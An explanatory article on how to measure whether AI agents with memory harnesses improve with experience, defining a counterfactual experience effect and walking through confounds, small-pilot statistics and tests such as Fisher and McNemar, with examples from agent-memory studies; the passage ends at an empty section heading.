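# How to Tell Whether an Autonomous AI Agent Improves with Experience

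## What does it mean for an agent to improve with experience?

An AI agent combines a language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots, with tools and a control program, and carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It might search a website, fix a software bug or fill in a form. The control program, or harness, gives the model its tools, instructions (the prompt), memory and limits. Many agents keep material such as notes or code from one task to the next, and their developers often say that the agents improve as they work. The usual evidence is a rising success rate over a short deployment. The success rate is the share of tasks that a stated grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, judges the agent to have completed.

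An agent's success rate can rise for reasons unrelated to what it retained from earlier tasks. The later tasks may have been easier, or the company running the agent may have switched to a better model halfway through. To distinguish learning from these other causes, we need a definition of improvement that does not depend on how the success rate changes over time.

### What changes while the model stays fixed

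A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that learn on the job, distinguishes two ways experience can improve an agent. Developers can train the model further, which changes its parameters, or leave the parameters alone and let the harness adapt. When an agent keeps notes, only its harness changes.

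Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions about their accounts. A customer asks for the date of her first purchase. The agent opens her account page, finds a table of recent orders and replies with the oldest date in it. The answer is wrong because the table lists only her last few orders, and the full history is on a separate page linked from there. The harness passes the model the information that its answer was wrong and has it write a note saying that the account page lists only recent orders, so the agent should follow the link to the full history. A week later, another customer asks how many orders he placed in his first year. The harness searches the notes, finds this one and adds it to the prompt, and the agent goes straight to the full history. The model's parameters are the same as they were a week earlier, but its prompt now includes the note.

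*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in general form. A fixed model F works through a sequence of tasks. At task t, the harness searches the memory Mₜ for relevant entries and builds a prompt from them, and F produces an answer. The harness then makes a new entry from the task, the answer and any feedback, which updates Mₜ to Mₜ₊₁.

*Experience Rot* (2026) compares four forms of memory: the earlier conversation itself, a memory file that the harness shows to the model in every new session, a few retrieved entries from that file, and a reusable script together with the file. On tasks that depended on an earlier one, agents without experience of the earlier task succeeded 3–10% of the time. Valid experience made the tasks possible in all four forms, but much of the gain disappeared when the experience was out of date, as the note about the link would be if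 the shop redesigned its account page. Success fell as the number of outdated examples in the conversation grew, from 46% with one to 33% with three and 26% with ten, while agents with valid examples stayed at 97–100%.

Even a stored script does not usually run by itself. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) reviews the best-known memory methods and observes that in all of them the stored skill, lesson or fact is an input to a model that still decides each step. The model can ignore or misapply a good note.

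### Routines and lessons

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a memory of routines, called workflows. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If the judgment is positive, the agent's model extracts one or more workflows from the record. Each workflow has a short description of a goal and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model is prompted to extract recurring sub-tasks and replace particular values with general names, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product. The harness then adds the workflows to the prompt for later tasks on the same website.

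In the shop, an agent that successfully found a customer's first purchase would store a workflow for opening the customer's full order history. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map website, the agent first stored "find a place by its name" and later used it as the first part of "get the zip code of a place". The agent stores nothing from a failed attempt if the evaluator detects the failure. Otherwise it stores a faulty workflow, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can make later work worse. Their agent completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that covers five websites, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written knowledge of the sites.

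*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons rather than routines, and takes them from failures as well as successes. Here too, a model judges each attempt without seeing the correct answer, and its judgment was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. It then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. It tries to extract the strategy that worked if the attempt succeeded, or the mistake to avoid if it failed. When a new task arrives, the harness compares its request numerically with those of earlier tasks, and puts the items from the most similar one into the prompt. The harness never deletes items. The note about recent orders is one such item. *ReasoningBank* could have stored it after the first wrong answer, whereas *Agent Workflow Memory* would have had to wait for an attempt that worked.

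With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, memory of this kind raised success on 684 WebArena tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%. With two other models, the gains were 7.2 and 4.6 points. On the shopping tasks, giving the agent the items from one earlier task raised its score from 39.0% to 49.7%, but giving it the items from four raised it only to 44.4%. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which tests a rival method, found a similar pattern over time. As *ReasoningBank* processed more tasks, its score on a separate set of tasks first rose and then fell. The gains from both methods are uncertain, because *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated both with a newer model and found no consistent improvement.

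### The experience effect

All of these results compare an agent that has a memory with one that has none, and the same comparison supplies the definition. The experience effect on a task is the agent's chance of completing that task with its accumulated memory, minus its chance of completing the same task, at the same time and with the same budget, without the memory. It is a counterfactual quantity, because it sets what happens against what would have happened otherwise. Let p(x, M, c) be the probability that the agent completes task x with memory M under conditions c. Then

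E = p(x, M, c) − p(x, ∅, c)

where ∅ is an empty memory. The conditions c include the model, the rest of the harness, the website, the grader and the budget of steps, attempts and text. The definition uses probabilities because a language model's output varies, and the same agent may fail a task on Monday that it would have completed on a second try.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calls this same difference "gain". It is a system's score on a problem with its history minus its score on the same problem without that history. Whatever makes the problem easy or hard for that system affects both scores, so it cancels out.

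The definition should include the budget because memory uses some of it. Ouyang and colleagues counted about 53,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task with *ReasoningBank* and 59,000 with *Agent Workflow Memory*, against 51,000 without memory. An agent that is allowed to use more tokens per task has an advantage that comes at least partly from the extra tokens rather than from experience.

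In a live deployment, the customer gets one answer, from the agent with its memory, so the company has no measurement of the formula's second term. It can get one by running a memory-free copy, which is the same agent with its memory emptied before every task. A company that has only the curve has to compare an early stretch of it with a late one instead.

Say the shop's agent handles 40 questions and gets 9 of the first 20 right and 14 of the last 20, a rise from 45% to 70%. Write S(X, M, c) for the average of p over a set of tasks X, with subscript 1 for the early stretch and 2 for the late one, and let M stand for whatever memory the agent held at each task. Chance aside, the before-and-after difference is

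D = S(X₂, M₂, c₂) − S(X₁, M₁, c₁)

Adding and subtracting the two scores that the agent would have reached without memory gives

D = E₂ − E₁ + B, where B = S(X₂, ∅, c₂) − S(X₁, ∅, c₁)

E₁ and E₂ are the average experience effects in the two stretches, and B is the change in score that an agent with no memory would have shown. Suppose that a sale in the second week brought in many easy questions about delivery dates, so that without memory the agent would have scored 40% on the early questions and 60% on the late ones. With memory, it scored 45% and 70%, so E₁ is 5 points, E₂ is 10 and B is 20. The agent's score rose by 25 points, and the sale accounts for 20 of them.

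Barring coincidence, D equals E₂ only if B is zero and the memory had no effect yet in the early stretch. For B to be zero, the difficulty of the tasks, the model, the website, the grading and the budget must all stay constant. Asawa and colleagues note that a rising curve is a reliable sign of learning when the problems are equally hard, but that in practice they are not. Changes in difficulty can also hide learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders its tasks from easy to hard, so an agent could learn a good deal while its success rate fell. The benchmark therefore scores the agent against a copy that starts every task afresh.

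A baseline is the score against which researchers measure a change, and the choice of baseline can matter as much as the method. Wang and colleagues compared their agent's score of 35.5% with a baseline of 23.5%, a gain of 12 points. But the baseline agent read web pages in two formats, while theirs used only one. When they ran the baseline agent on that single format, it scored 15.0%, which makes the gain 20.5 points.

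An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Ouyang and colleagues took the lessons from failures out of *ReasoningBank*, and the success rate on the shopping tasks dropped from 49.7% to 46.5%. Guan and colleagues removed their agents' library of written skills but still let the agents see the earlier tasks and feedback. The average score hardly changed, which suggests that the library itself added little.

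A confound is anything other than the memory that changed over the same period and could have caused the same rise. The delivery questions were a confound in the shop example. A control holds a confound fixed or measures how much of the rise it caused. Giving the same questions in the same week to the agent and to a copy of it without memory controls for the sale.

### Four things that people call improvement

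The word "improve" covers several different changes, and a success rate does not treat them alike.

An agent may start to succeed at a kind of task it used to fail. The shop example follows a case that Ouyang and colleagues describe, in which an agent without memory checked only the recent orders and gave the wrong date for a first purchase. The agent with memory went through the full history and found the right date. Most people mean this kind of change when they say that an agent has learned, and a success rate measures it directly.

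The agent may also recall an answer. If a second employee asks for the same customer's first purchase, the agent can read the date from its notes without opening the website. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents, one that has kept the solutions to 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0 and another that has kept the quadratic formula, which also solves other quadratics. Recall is useful wherever the same questions come back, and it counts towards the experience effect defined above. But a completed task adds the same amount to the success rate in either case, so we cannot tell from that rate alone whether the agent could solve an equation it had not met.

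An agent can also improve by doing the same work in fewer steps. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, an agent asked to buy the cheapest of the best-rated men's shoes took 29 steps without memory, many of them looking for the right category, and 10 steps with memory. Both attempts succeeded, so their success rates are the same. The success rate would differ only if the slower agent ran into a limit and failed, which nearly happened here because the limit was 30 steps. To measure efficiency, evaluators have to count steps, time or cost separately, or include them in the score. Asawa and colleagues include them in a test where an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database and is scored on the share of its 15 allowed exploratory queries that it leaves unused.

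Improvement is harder to distinguish from progress within a single project. Suppose the shop also has its agent rewrite 300 product descriptions over a week. By Friday 280 are finished, but the agent may be no better at writing them than it was on Monday. If the operator counts the project as one task, the success rate can't reflect any change until the end. If the operator counts each day's session as a task, the rate may rise simply because less work remains. The definition of the experience effect mostly avoids these problems because it treats the half-finished catalogue as part of the conditions, so an agent with an empty memory would start Friday from the same 280 descriptions. But if the agent leaves notes to itself among the project files, the operator has to decide, preferably before the trial, which files count as memory and which as work.

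### Why pilots are small

A company that wants to know whether its agent is learning often has only one pilot to judge from, consisting of a single run with tens of tasks. A run is one pass through a sequence of tasks, starting with an empty memory. One reason for the limited data is that the tasks must be done in order, because each adds to the memory used for the next. A run therefore can't be split across many machines, and forty one-hour tasks take a full working week. Somebody usually has to check the results as well. Repeating a run is also difficult because real customers ask their questions once, and a second run would need the same questions and the shop as it was on the first day.

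Researchers who work with fixed benchmarks escape some of these constraints, but Ye and colleagues found that almost all studies of web agents report only one run, which they attribute partly to cost. Asawa and colleagues ran every system five times, and the most expensive system cost $62.80 per full run. Published curves can also make a short pilot look long enough. In Wang and colleagues' example curve for the map website, most of the rise comes within the first 40 tasks.

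Small trials of other kinds often have no comparison group. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, an evaluation of a training programme in Thailand, explains that it had none because no organisation would release extra staff to serve as an untrained group, and because the programme ran as a service rather than as a trial. A shop has a similar reason to refuse, since a proper comparison could require it to serve some customers with an agent whose notes it has deliberately deleted.

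## What can a pilot run without controls show?

*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes a pilot without controls. Its agent, also called Sophia, runs continuously and sets some of its own tasks. Over 36 hours, the agent's success rate on hard tasks rose from 20% to 60%. The agent had a memory throughout, and the paper reports no comparison with an agent that lacked one.

### The Sophia pilot

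Sophia worked in a browser sandbox, a web environment with no connection to the live internet. A verifier program briefly reported whether each web task had succeeded. Every five minutes of simulated time, a new entry appeared in a feed about an invented user, for example that the user was reading documents or had been stressed and idle for an hour. Some tasks came from the user, and the agent set others for itself, guided by a long-term goal of becoming a knowledgeable and trustworthy desk companion.

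The model's parameters stayed fixed, and the harness stored the goal, context, reasoning and outcome of each success for use in later prompts. The harness also has a component that Sun and colleagues call System 3, which chooses goals, has several copies of the model explore different plans, and uses another model to discard faulty ones.

Sun and colleagues sorted tasks by length into easy (1–3 steps), medium (4–8) and hard (more than 8). At the start, after 24 hours and after 36 hours, they measured how often the agent succeeded on its first attempt. The success rate stayed about the same on easy tasks and tripled on hard ones. They also counted reasoning steps on recurring problems, such as errors from a web service. From the second occurrence onwards, the agent needed three or four steps, about 80% fewer than the first time.

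Sun and colleagues do not say how many tasks each tier contained or whether the agent faced the same tasks at all three times. Chance could easily produce the rise from 20% to 60% if the tier had five tasks, but not if it had a hundred. The only task count they give is 13, the number of self-assigned tasks the agent carried out between hours 12 and 18, while the user was idle. They describe a single run, and Ye and colleagues advise caution with single-run results because repeated runs can differ widely.

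Sun and colleagues introduce the study as exploratory and small-scale, and leave systematic ablations and comparisons with other designs to future work. Yet in the caption to their chart of success rates, they write that it "quantitatively validates that System 3 enables experience-driven capability evolution". They also write there that the agent mastered tasks beyond the limits of agents that do not adapt, although they tested no such agent. Their caveat is accurate, but the evidence does not support the causal claim in the caption.

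In the formula D = E₂ − E₁ + B, D is 40 points here, and E₁ is zero because Sophia started with no experience. The published figures do not include B, the change without memory, so experience may account for all, some or none of the rise. To find B, Sun and colleagues would have needed to empty the agent's memory but keep the rest of System 3, because its planning and checking could help with hard tasks from the first hour.

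The fall in reasoning steps is easier to trace to memory. In one example, the user showed the same signs of stress as before, and the agent retrieved its earlier plan (open a breathing exercise, click start, wait) and carried it out without reasoning through the problem again. A log of that retrieval links the drop in steps to memory far more directly than a success rate can. It supports a claim about recall, because the agent reused a stored plan on a problem it had already solved.

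### Other explanations for a rise

Educational researchers faced the same problem decades ago. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) discuss a design in which a researcher tests one group of students, gives them some treatment and tests them again. They introduce it as a "bad example", though they think it worth using when nothing better is possible. Its errors tend to make the treatment look more effective than it is. *The quality of the evidence base for clinical pathway effectiveness*, a review of studies of standardised hospital care plans, found that simple before-and-after studies tend to overestimate effects.

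Campbell and Stanley list the things besides the treatment that could change the second score. Seven of them apply to an agent pilot, in which the treatment is the agent's accumulated experience.

Campbell and Stanley call outside events between the two tests "history". In 1940, students were reading Nazi propaganda for a study of attitudes when France fell, and the news probably changed their attitudes more than the reading did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a modern example, a major model update released mid-study. For the shop's agent, a redesigned account page would count too. Campbell and Stanley accept the one-group design for much laboratory work in the physical sciences, where researchers can shut out such events. Sophia's offline sandbox gave some of this protection, but the simulated user's behaviour still varied from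 hour to hour.

"Maturation" covers changes within people that come with time, such as growing older, hungrier or more tired, and recovery that would have happened anyway. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, describe two reviews of psychological debriefing, a group discussion held soon after a traumatic event. One covered 50 studies of early support, which varied in quality and method, and noted that symptoms became less severe in most of the debriefing-based programmes. The other covered 15 randomised trials and found no consistent evidence that debriefing reduced the risk of symptoms compared with doing nothing.

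An agent's surroundings can change during a run even when its model's parameters are fixed. Over 36 hours, a browser may accumulate saved logins, downloaded files and half-finished work, all of which can make later tasks easier even if the agent's memory contains no useful notes. A long session can also make later tasks harder by filling the prompt with irrelevant text.

Taking a test can raise the next score. Campbell and Stanley cite gains of three to five IQ points among people who take a second intelligence test, even when nobody has told them which questions they missed. An agent without memory is easier to study than a person because it cannot carry anything over from one test to the next. Sophia has memory, so if it was given the same hard tasks at hours 0, 24 and 36, it may have stored solutions during the first test and reused them later. Evaluators can prevent this by testing the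 agent with a frozen memory, a saved copy that the agent can read but not change.

The measuring instrument may also change, a problem that Campbell and Stanley call "instrumentation". Teachers who mark essays may become stricter or more careless between the two tests. Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the early and late essays together so that the markers do not know which came first. With agents, a person who checks the work every day may start to skim once the agent seems reliable, and a language model used as a grader may change when its provider updates it. The same remedy works if the operator saves the transcripts and has one grader judge them all at the end, in random order.

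Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. Campbell and Stanley give an invented class whose average is 10 on both tests, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The spread of scores is also the same both times, so the expected second score of a student who first scored 7 is

10 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 8.5

These students seem to have gained 1.5 points, although nothing has changed. The students who scored 7 had worse luck than average the first time, and their luck was usually closer to average the second time.

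In an agent pilot, this can look like a large improvement. Suppose the shop's agent has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, with or without its notes. It tries 20 questions and gets about ten wrong. The company has it write notes on those ten and try them again, and this time it gets about five right. Success on these questions has risen from zero to about 50%, though the notes contributed nothing. A company that switches on an agent's memory after an unusually bad week will see a milder version of the same effect.

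Sun and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they sorted the tasks by length, not by the agent's earlier score. Campbell and Stanley note that a group chosen for reasons unrelated to its score is less likely to regress toward the mean, even if its first score is extreme. However, the abstract of *Sophia* gives a success figure only for the hard tier, and the most striking of several results is usually due in part to luck.

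The last two threats are selection and dropout. Campbell and Stanley use "selection" for differences between the people in the groups being compared, and "experimental mortality" for people leaving before the second test. Their summary table marks the one-group design as safe from both, because the same people take both tests. They also warn readers not to trust any mark in the table without understanding the reason for it, and this reason often doesn't hold for agents. The same agent takes both tests, but its score is an average over tasks, and the tasks may differ between tests.

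If the tasks differ over the run, selection can bias the result because later tasks may be easier. Sorting tasks by length only partly guards against this, since a 9-step task and a 30-step task both count as hard. Sophia also set some of its own tasks, and if any of these counted towards its score, the agent partly chose its own test. Dropout can bias the result when tasks are missing from the record. Suppose an agent answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, a success rate of 60%. If four of the eight failures were sessions that timed out, and the log omits them, the rate becomes 12 out of 16, or 75%.

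Counting only first attempts, as Sun and colleagues did, prevents an agent from seeming to improve just because it gets more tries, a problem that is not on Campbell and Stanley's list. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts on a set of web tasks, but 73.6% of the time it succeeded at least once in eight attempts. An agent that got more tries later in a pilot could therefore seem to improve by about nine points. Counting only first attempts also stops a company from counting reruns of failed tasks, as in the example of the ten questions.

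First-attempt scoring removes the effect of repeated testing on a task if "first" means the first time the agent has ever met that task. If it means the first try in each round of testing, the agent may have practised in earlier rounds. Sun and colleagues do not say which they meant. First-attempt scoring also does not control for outside events, changes in the agent's surroundings, changes in grading, an easier mix of tasks or missing failures, or for regression to the mean when the starting point was an unusually bad spell.

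### How a project can improve while the agent does not

Zhang (2026), in *Deep Researcher Agent*, reports a much longer deployment of an agent that runs machine-learning experiments around the clock. In each cycle, a language model reads a description of the project and a log of earlier results, decides what to try, changes the code and starts training. When the training ends, the model reads the outcome and updates the log. Zhang ran the agent on four projects for more than 30 days and more than 500 cycles. In the best project, the target measure improved by 52% over more than 200 experiments, with most of the gain in the first 50.

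Zhang reports this as progress in the project and offers no measure of the agent's own ability. The two are easy to confuse, because a research project can improve through search alone. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes such an agent as a policy

π(cₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where cₜ is the next configuration to try, Hₜ₋₁ is the record of all results so far, and π is the agent's way of choosing. The record H grows with every experiment, and the best result in it can never get worse. All this can happen while π stays exactly the same.

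The best result so far would improve even if the agent ignored H and tried configurations at random. Each of the first n random tries is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that the nth try sets a new record is 1/n. These chances add up to about 4.5 records in the first 50 tries and only 1.4 in the next 150. Random search therefore produces the pattern Zhang observed, with quick gains at first and then a long, slow stretch.

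*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods for tuning the training of a small language model, each given 24 hours of computing time. All the methods started from an error of about 0.991. Random sampling reduced it to 0.9873 and an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the code reduced it to 0.9770, so random sampling achieved about a quarter of the agent's gain. A standard optimisation algorithm from 2011, which uses earlier results to choose its next try, reached 0.9768.

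An agent with access to the record does not necessarily use it well. Ferreira and colleagues also tested two methods in which a smaller language model saw every earlier trial, including those that crashed because the processor ran out of memory. With these methods, 48% and 61% of trials still crashed for this reason, compared with 56% for random sampling.

A control can separate the benefit of seeing earlier results from the benefit of making more attempts. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had agents make five successive changes to the settings of each of 30 machine-learning experiments. A score of 0 matches the starting settings, and 1 matches a reference result from the original research. An agent based on the model Qwen3-32B scored 0.148 when it could see the results of its earlier changes and 0.052 when it could not, so about two thirds of its gain depended on seeing them.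 The score was based on the last configuration rather than the best one, so a lucky find midway counted only if the agent kept it. Under this rule, random search scored −0.034, slightly worse than making no change.

The Qwen3-32B agent used its experience, but only within one project. A researcher who has tried ten settings on one model and dataset has learned something about them, but may be no better prepared for the next project. To test whether Zhang's agent became a better researcher, one would start it on a new project twice, once with what it had kept from the old project and once with an empty log.

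Further details make it hard to credit the 52% to the agent's learning. People gave the agent new instructions about once every three to five days, mostly for major changes of direction such as switching to another type of model. The figure comes from the best of four projects, and Zhang gives no figure for the other three. The agent's log held at most 2,000 characters and kept only its 15 most recent decisions, so most of what carried over from week to week was probably the improved code.

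### What an uncontrolled pilot can establish

A pilot run without controls can support claims about what happened during the run, because these need no comparison. Zhang's deployment shows that an agent can run experiments for a month with occasional human direction. The language model cost $0.08–0.16 a day. The agent had to test its code briefly before each full training run, and 18% of planned experiments failed this test, often because of missing imports or mismatched data shapes. Fewer than 3% of the remaining runs crashed later. These numbers are useful to anyone planning a similar system, whether or not the agent learned anything. Zhang's claim that the design cuts costs by a factor of 10 to 20 does need a comparison, and Zhang calculated the cost of the conventional agent instead of measuring it.

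Sophia's pilot likewise shows that the agent could keep working for six hours while its user was idle, on tasks it had set itself. A single occurrence is enough to show that something is possible. This is also true of failures. If a company sees its agent delete a customer's order even once, it has learned something important.

*Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* lists seven legitimate purposes for small preliminary studies in medicine, including checking that the whole procedure works, trying out the forms for recording data, estimating how quickly participants will join and choosing the main outcome measure. The list does not include testing whether the treatment works. For the shop, the equivalent questions are whether the logs capture every session, whether two people grading the same answer agree, how many suitable questions arrive each day, and whether to count correct answers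 or satisfied customers. *A tutorial on pilot studies* says that most pilot proposals lack clear criteria for success on such points. The shop could set its criteria beforehand, such as complete logs for 95% of sessions.

A pilot can also supply numbers for planning a controlled test. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, mentions the spread of the outcome and the success rate in the control group. A pilot without a control group can offer only a rough substitute for that success rate, which is the agent's score at the start, before its memory holds anything useful. Sophia's 20% is one such estimate. These estimates can be very imprecise. In Sim's example, 15% of 40 patients respond to a treatment, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 7% to 29%.

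Sim argues against using a pilot's apparent effect to set the size of the main study. That size should depend on the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which is a question of judgement. The shop might decide that its agent's memory is worth maintaining if it adds at least five points to the success rate. If the shop saw a rise of 40 points in a pilot and sized its test for that effect, the test would probably be too small to detect a gain of five or ten.

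A promising pilot also should not settle whether the main study goes ahead. Sim cites simulations of pilots with a control group, in which researchers proceeded whenever the observed effect exceeded the smallest one that mattered. When the treatment had no effect, 19% of the pilots still exceeded that threshold. A pilot like Sophia's has no control group, so any of the changes on Campbell and Stanley's list could also have caused its rise.

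## How many tasks does it take to tell a rise from chance?

An agent that has learned nothing will still do better in some weeks than in others, and these swings are larger when it attempts fewer tasks. A statistical test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one observed. It makes sense to run this test before looking for the cause of the rise, which the test can't identify.

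### The binomial model

The simplest model treats each task as the toss of a biased coin. The agent succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other tasks. Over n tasks, its success rate will be p on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 50%, this comes to 16 points for 10 tasks, 11 points for 20 and 5 points for 100.

Whether an agent succeeds at a task depends partly on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) twice asked an agent to add the same feature to Django, a tool for building websites, using the setting that should make a model's output repeatable. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a phrase. In one, the agent went on to search a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole folder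 and succeeded.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a similar effect on whole scores by testing one trained model twice on a range of benchmarks. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Under the binomial model, the difference between two scores on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of up to 10 points.

We know the observed rate, p̂, and want a range of plausible values for p. The textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the normal, bell-shaped distribution. For one success in five tasks, it runs from −15% to 55%. For no successes, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that five failures prove the agent can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried this method on simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions,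 the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every value of p for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that goes with that p. Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For one success in five, the interval is 4% to 62%.

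### A rise from 20% to 60%

Sun and colleagues don't say how many hard tasks Sophia's rise is based on, so the sample sizes in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much our ability to tell the rise from chance depends on that number.

| Assumed tasks at each time | Successes, start and end | 95% interval at start | 95% interval at end | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 3 | 4–62% | 23–88% | p = 0.52 |
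| 10 | 2 and 6 | 6–51% | 31–83% | p = 0.17 |
| 20 | 4 and 12 | 8–42% | 39–78% | p = 0.02 |

The last column gives the p-value (a different quantity from the p in the binomial model), which is the chance of a result at least as uneven as the observed one if the agent's ability had not changed. With five tasks at each time, the agent succeeded on one early task and three late ones. If its ability had not changed, any four of the ten tasks would be equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 210 ways to choose four from ten. In 50 of these, one success is early and three are late. Including all other splits at least this uneven, in either direction, brings the count to 110 of the 210, or 52%. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

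So with five tasks at each time, the rise could easily be due to chance, but with 20 it would be unlikely to be. Neither overlapping intervals nor a large p-value shows that the success rate stayed the same. The two intervals in the bottom row overlap slightly even though the difference is significant, and three successes in five tasks are compatible with a true rate of 88%.

The shop's agent got 9 of its first 20 questions right and 14 of its last 20, a rise of 25 percentage points. The same test gives a p-value of 0.20, so these 40 questions are too few to tell the rise from chance.

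Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about the success rates and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then one success in five followed by three in five gives an 88% probability that the later rate is higher. This sounds much more favourable than Fisher's p = 0.52, but the calculation gives 50% before any data, and it treats the early and late rates as unrelated, which excludes the possibility that the agent stayed exactly the same. An 88% chance may be enough for the shop to keep the agent's notes for another month, but it is weak support for a published claim.

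### Choosing the number of tasks

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real improvement of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. To compare a success rate of p₁ in one period with p₂ in another, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power, the number of tasks needed in each period is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For 20% against 60%, this gives (1.36 + 0.53)²/0.16, or about 23 tasks per period. For 60% against 80%, it gives about 81. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation behind the formula, so a pilot that will use it needs a few more.

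Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, because the difference is squared in the formula's denominator. To detect a rise in its agent's success rate from 60% to 65%, the shop needs about 1,470 questions in each period, and few pilots have close to that many.

Small pilots also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 4 of its first 20 tasks. Under Fisher's test, the rise is significant only if the agent succeeds on at least 11 of the last 20, a gain of 35 points. If the true gain is 15 points, the measured gain will either fall short of significance or be more than twice the true one.

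A handful of tasks can be enough if the agent goes from always failing to always succeeding. Four failures followed by four successes give p = 0.03. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) observes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because its chance of doing so by luck was close to zero. But Wang argues that the ordinary standards apply again once a system has some successes on such problems. They therefore apply to Sophia, which already succeeded on 20% of its hard tasks at the start.

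### Testing on the same tasks twice

Giving the agent the same tasks both times removes the noise from differences in difficulty between early and late tasks. The shop could write 30 questions with known answers and ask the agent all of them on day 1 and again on day 14, with its memory frozen during each test. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Right on day 14 | Wrong on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
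| **Right on day 1** | 11 | 1 |
| **Wrong on day 1** | 8 | 10 |

The agent's score rose from 12 out of 30 (40%) to 19 (63%). Fisher's test, which assumes the two sets of answers are unrelated, gives p = 0.12. The exact McNemar test uses only the nine questions on which the result changed, of which the agent gained eight and lost one. If its ability had not changed, each of the nine would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like nine tosses of a fair coin. Eight or more heads come up in 10 of the 512 possible sequences, and doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided fall in the score gives 20/512, or p = 0.04.

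Pairing helps because a question that is hard on day 1 is usually still hard on day 14. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to statistics for testing language models, gives the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the difference between two average scores as

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/n

where A and B are the scores on a single question. The covariance term is positive when both versions of a system tend to succeed on the same questions, and an unpaired comparison has to do without it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures the saving for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer questions for every pair, typically by a factor of 2.15. An agent and its own earlier self are probably more alike than two different models, so the saving for a pilot could be larger.

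*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) applies the McNemar test to agents that carry lessons from one attempt at a task to the next. On 69 questions about a large database of facts, one search method with this memory solved ten questions that it failed without it, and failed two that it solved without it (p = 0.04). With a simpler search method, the memory gained five questions and lost four (p = 1). The paper's main results include 19 comparisons of an agent with and without some form of memory, and four had p-values below 0.05. If none of the memories had any effect, we would expect about one such result at most. Some of the effects are therefore probably real, but one of the four could easily be luck.

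The McNemar test cannot give a significant result when fewer than six tasks change. Five gains and no losses give p = 2/32, or 0.06, while six gains and no losses give 2/64, or 0.03. On a test of 60 tasks, six is ten percentage points. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that a system that tries to correct a model's wrong answers can gain only as many tasks as the model originally failed. In one of Sethi's own experiments, the system could correct at most four errors, so even perfect correction would not have been significant. The same limit applies to memory. If the shop's agent gets 26 of the 30 questions right on day 1, it can gain only four more, so the shop needs harder questions.

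Sethi also found that, in a test on 60 maths problems, the three methods meant to replace doubtful answers never replaced one, so the comparison could not have shown whether they worked. A team that sees no gain from its agent's notes can easily check the logs to see how often the harness retrieved any.

### Eighteen tasks in MemoHarness

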